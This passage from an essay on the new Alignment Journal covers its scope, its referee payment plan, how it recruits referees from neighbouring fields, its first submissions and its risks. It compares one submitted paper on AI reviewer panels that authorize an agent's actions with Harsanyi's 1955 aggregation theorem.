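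One ODYSSEY paper came out of Aaronson and Dunbar's work on Christiano's conjecture. They wanted to know which random networks behave like random functions, so that you can infer almost nothing about the next output from the one you've seen. They showed that very wide networks behave this way if the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4 on standard normal inputs, so it meets this condition only if you subtract that average.

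An anonymous referee called this "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. It was already known that the values inside a very wide random network approximately follow a joint normal distribution. The referee also traced the paper's version of the conjecture to earlier work by Neyman and colleagues on reversible circuits. These comments quickly show a reader how much is new, but the referee didn't name any of the known results about random networks, so readers who want to compare them have to find them elsewhere.

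The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote and signed the abstract for Abram Demski's paper on when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would want to change itself into a different kind of agent. Herrmann thought the more important contribution might be Demski's definition of a "fair" decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had needed but could not define precisely. Demski also proved that in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself, and gave conditions under which this trust is justified.

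Herrmann warned that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", because the contribution is mainly conceptual. He also pointed out that Demski assumes instances of the agent can recognize each other and coordinate, and that the framework suits UDT better than its rivals. A page like this would have helped readers of the functional decision theory (FDT) preprint.

Herrmann's comparison with earlier work draws mainly on the forums. Philosophers have discussed a similar question since at least 1984, when Derek Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if, by its own standards, people should believe some other theory. Neither Demski's abstract nor Herrmann's mentions this. Herrmann may have known of the connection and thought it too loose to include, but a reviewer abstract can only include precursors its writer considers relevant.

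### What the journal accepts

The organizers then started a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, which they announced in 2026. The managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. For each paper, a senior editor usually recruits an action editor, who finds the referees and leads the review.

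The senior editors include Kosoy, Murfet, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Benjamin Van Roy, who works on reinforcement learning at Stanford. The seven advisers include Aaronson, Christiano, Conitzer, Hutter and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Advisers don't normally handle papers, but any who agree to serve as an ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors.

The journal is for theory, or for experiments that test it. According to the Alignment Journal's statement of scope, a paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Editors apply three criteria:

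- Correctness: the proofs and arguments hold, and serious caveats appear prominently.
- Insight: the paper advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, it is the most valuable thing they could read now.

The editors reject some kinds of paper without sending them to referees, including benchmark papers, surveys "without deep synthesis" and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. Publishing such results could prevent a good deal of repetition, because few authors write them up. MIRI, for example, published almost nothing about the private research that it later said had largely failed.

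Authors must post a preprint, and they can't publish the same paper in another journal. The editors will consider an expanded version of a conference paper, but they give adding the omitted proofs as an example of too small an expansion. That seems a mistake for a theory journal, because omitted proofs, such as those for logical induction, are what a referee should check. The referees decide whether an expansion is substantial enough, though, so an author could still ask for an exception.

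### Paying referees

The Alignment Journal's April 2026 plan gives a possible payment formula. A referee would get $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, $100 for each week before a four-week deadline, and $300 for the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, this works out as follows:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
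|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Quality bonus | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The founders thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on referees, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They expected to adjust the payment formula, or to stop paying referees if payment had bad effects.

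The evidence that paying referees works is modest. NeuroDojo (2025), a blog about academic life, discusses a trial by Cotton and colleagues in which a journal offered some referees $250. The offer led to about 8% more completed reviews, and reviews arrived about a day sooner. Paying three referees that amount for each of 1,000 papers a year would cost $750,000. The trial provides less evidence about quality, because many of the editors didn't grade the reviews. The Alignment Journal would offer more money and handle far fewer papers, but its payment formula depends on editors grading every review.

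The formula also doesn't specifically reward referees for finding earlier work. Searching an unfamiliar literature takes time, and each week of delay costs the referee $100. The quality bonus is larger, so the editors could correct this by requiring an excellent review to name the closest earlier results and explain how the paper differs from them. The specialist who gave MIRI nine references on delayed feedback in 2016 would have earned the bonus easily.

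### Finding referees who know the older work

The journal's plan to recruit referees from neighbouring fields is the feature most likely to catch papers that repeat earlier work. Machine learning conferences draw most of their referees from the people who submit papers. The founders preferred a journal partly because it would let them recruit referees from outside that group, although specialists who have never heard of the journal are harder to recruit than submitters who are obliged to review.

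Editors will use language models to suggest reviewers. In its post on AI tools, the Alignment Journal argues that models suit this task because they can draw on extensive information about researchers' public work and translate concepts between fields. An editor can easily dismiss a bad suggestion. If a model had been given Slepnev's 2012 draft and had suggested a game theorist, it wouldn't have mattered that Slepnev didn't know the term "program equilibrium".

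The journal also lists papers under review on its website, where anyone can volunteer to referee them, and the editors choose among the volunteers. SciPost Physics, a fairly new journal, invites reports in a similar way. Volunteers are likely to care about the paper, but most will already follow alignment research. An economist who doesn't follow it won't see the list, so the editors still need to approach such people directly.

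Referees and authors may use AI as they like. The journal may also buy a specialized AI report on each paper, for about $30 to $50, and show it to referees after they have submitted their own reports, so that it doesn't influence them. The best evidence on such reports comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review at a cost of under $1 a paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, including detecting technical errors, but the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. Models have improved since, and finding an earlier theorem is a different task from judging how much a paper adds to it. An editor could have a model list possible precursors and leave the comparison to a specialist.

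Authors also have less reason to hide a precursor if the journal doesn't insist on strict novelty. Admitting that half a paper is old risks rejection at most journals, but this one could accept a paper because it shows that an alignment idea matches an older theory and explains what follows from the match. Kosoy's discovery that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published the correct update rule in 1993 would be a good subject. If editors took this policy to mean that novelty needs no checking, they could accept papers that unknowingly repeat earlier work, so referees should still look for earlier versions of every main result.

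### The first submissions

Riedel had hoped to receive the first papers in April 2026 at the earliest, but the journal began inviting selected authors only around September. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that anyone could now submit. At that time, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Those four papers needed nine referees in total and had three.

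The abstract of one paper, on whether capable agents must contain a model of their world, is a good example of how to describe earlier work. It identifies an existing theorem and the two assumptions that the new theorem drops: that the agent acts deterministically and that it can observe everything relevant.

Another paper, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, shows what a referee from a neighbouring field could add. It proposes that a panel of AI reviewers approve an agent's actions, even if none of the reviewers shares the goals of the agent's owner. Suppose the owner values profit and safety equally, one reviewer cares only about profit, and another cares only about safety. If both judge a proposal to be an improvement, the owner gains too. With two reviewers of each kind, the owner can ignore one disapproval, because any three approvals include at least one of each kind.

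Suppose the rule allows up to k reviewers to disapprove. The paper's main theorem is roughly that the panel is safe exactly when the owner's utility is a weighted sum of the reviewers' utilities, and is still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' utilities after k reviewers are removed. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a closely related theorem. If a society and its members all maximize expected utility, and the society prefers whatever all its members prefer, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

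The abstract doesn't mention Harsanyi, though few abstracts have room for precursors. The new paper goes well beyond his theorem, since it also covers disapprovals, long sequences of decisions and reviewers who vote strategically. But an expert on social choice could tell readers in a sentence or two how much of the central result comes from Harsanyi. The paper had no referees yet when the journal opened to everyone.

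### Distill and other precedents

ILIAD's organizers took some inspiration from Distill, an online machine learning journal that began in 2017 and published clear explanations with interactive diagrams. Its editors announced a one-year hiatus in 2021, but the journal never resumed. The editors, who were volunteers, wrote that running a journal had burned them out. They also found it hard to judge an article independently after helping its authors improve it, and they had come to think that most authors could publish such work themselves.

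The Alignment Journal has avoided some of Distill's problems. It won't support interactive diagrams, and it has a head of operations and someone to build its software. But it plans to pay referees and not editors, even though editors will have a lot to do. They have to find specialists in fields they may not know, grade the reviews and settle disputes over reviewer abstracts. If they tire as Distill's editors did, paying referees well won't keep the journal running.

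Editors may also end up coaching authors, as Distill's did. ODYSSEY's organizers expected about 25 submissions, so they accepted that mentoring and editorial decisions would overlap, and planned to separate them if the proceedings grew. Authors who have never written for academics will need this help most, so it would be better for it to come from someone with no say in the editorial decision.

Riedel has pointed to the physics journal *Quantum* as a more encouraging example. It has lasted about ten years on volunteer work and fees of around $700, which it waives for authors who ask. Its editors seem able to reject poor papers by hand. But they had an easier start, because many academics in their field already refereed for each other.

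The Unjournal, which mostly covers quantitative research, publishes evaluations and ratings of papers without being a journal, so a paper can be assessed publicly and still appear elsewhere. David Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, also co-wrote several of the Alignment Journal's posts. For finding repeated results alone, a service like this would probably be cheaper than a journal, and it could cover old forum posts that will never become papers. A journal also gives authors a publication for their CVs, which matters for attracting work from academics.

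### Risks

The founders expect paying referees to cause some of the journal's problems. Editors might grade their friends' reviews generously, and referees might suspect that favourable reports earn more. Outsiders might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic funds. Some referees, including many government employees and some foreign students in the United States, can't accept the money. The journal plans to let them direct it to a charity, which is a weaker incentive.

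The journal's funding and parent organization could also cause conflicts of interest. The parent organization, Principles of Intelligence, runs the PIBBSS fellowship, whose fellows are likely to submit papers. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support in the hope of making their kind of research more prestigious. Riedel thought company money would bring too much bias, and appearance of bias, to be worth accepting, but he would consider personal donations from the companies' employees. In April the founders had not yet settled on a conflict-of-interest policy.

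Authors take a risk too, because a paper in the Alignment Journal can't also appear in an established journal, and a hiring committee in economics or philosophy may never have heard of the new one. The famous names on its boards will help, but committees tend to rely on rankings that take years to build. Submission could also be embarrassing, since anyone can infer a rejection if a paper appears on the public list and is never published. Unlike machine learning researchers, philosophers aren't used to this.

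Riedel also worried that a journal of mathematical work might seem less rigorous if it published philosophy, whose standards are less objective. The journal's scope now includes decision theory and moral philosophy. Riedel had also said that the journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field. None of the eight senior editors is an economist, although alignment theory has often overlapped with older work by economists and game theorists, including their work on program equilibrium, ambiguity and the grain of truth problem.

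The most serious danger for this purpose is that the same small group will write, referee and edit the papers. Herrmann's abstract is a mild example. He had written about Cartesian frames with Garrabrant, and Demski drew on that work, so Herrmann was well qualified to check the formalism but not much of an outsider. The founders' usual wording may add to the problem. A reader complained that their first announcement seemed to address LessWrong rather than the wider academic world. Riedel replied that this was just how they talked, and promised more conventional wording.

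Riedel hopes to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which also favors using alignment researchers as reviewers. The people who will agree to review an alignment paper on short notice are mostly alignment researchers, while a busy economist may take a month to reply to the request.

### What would show success

The founders intend to measure how quickly referees return their reviews, whether editors agree about the quality of those reviews, and how satisfied authors are. A journal could do well on all three measures while publishing repeated results, because an author will be satisfied if the referees are friends who praise the paper within two weeks, even if its results aren't new.

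The editors could check whether the journal reduces reinvention by counting how many referee reports name relevant work that the author had missed, and how often the author then changes a claim. In 2016, most of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers pointed MIRI to such work. If the journal's referees hardly ever do so, authors may have become much better at searching, or the editors may be choosing the wrong referees. The editors could find out which by sending a few accepted papers to a specialist from another field and asking only whether the main result was already known.

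The journal should also publish the share of its referees who had never worked on alignment, and the share of its papers with at least one such referee. Citations in economics, philosophy or statistics journals would be good evidence that specialists are reading the results, but they will take several years to appear. An earlier sign would be a submission from an academic with no connection to the field who read an accepted paper and noticed that an old theorem could improve it.
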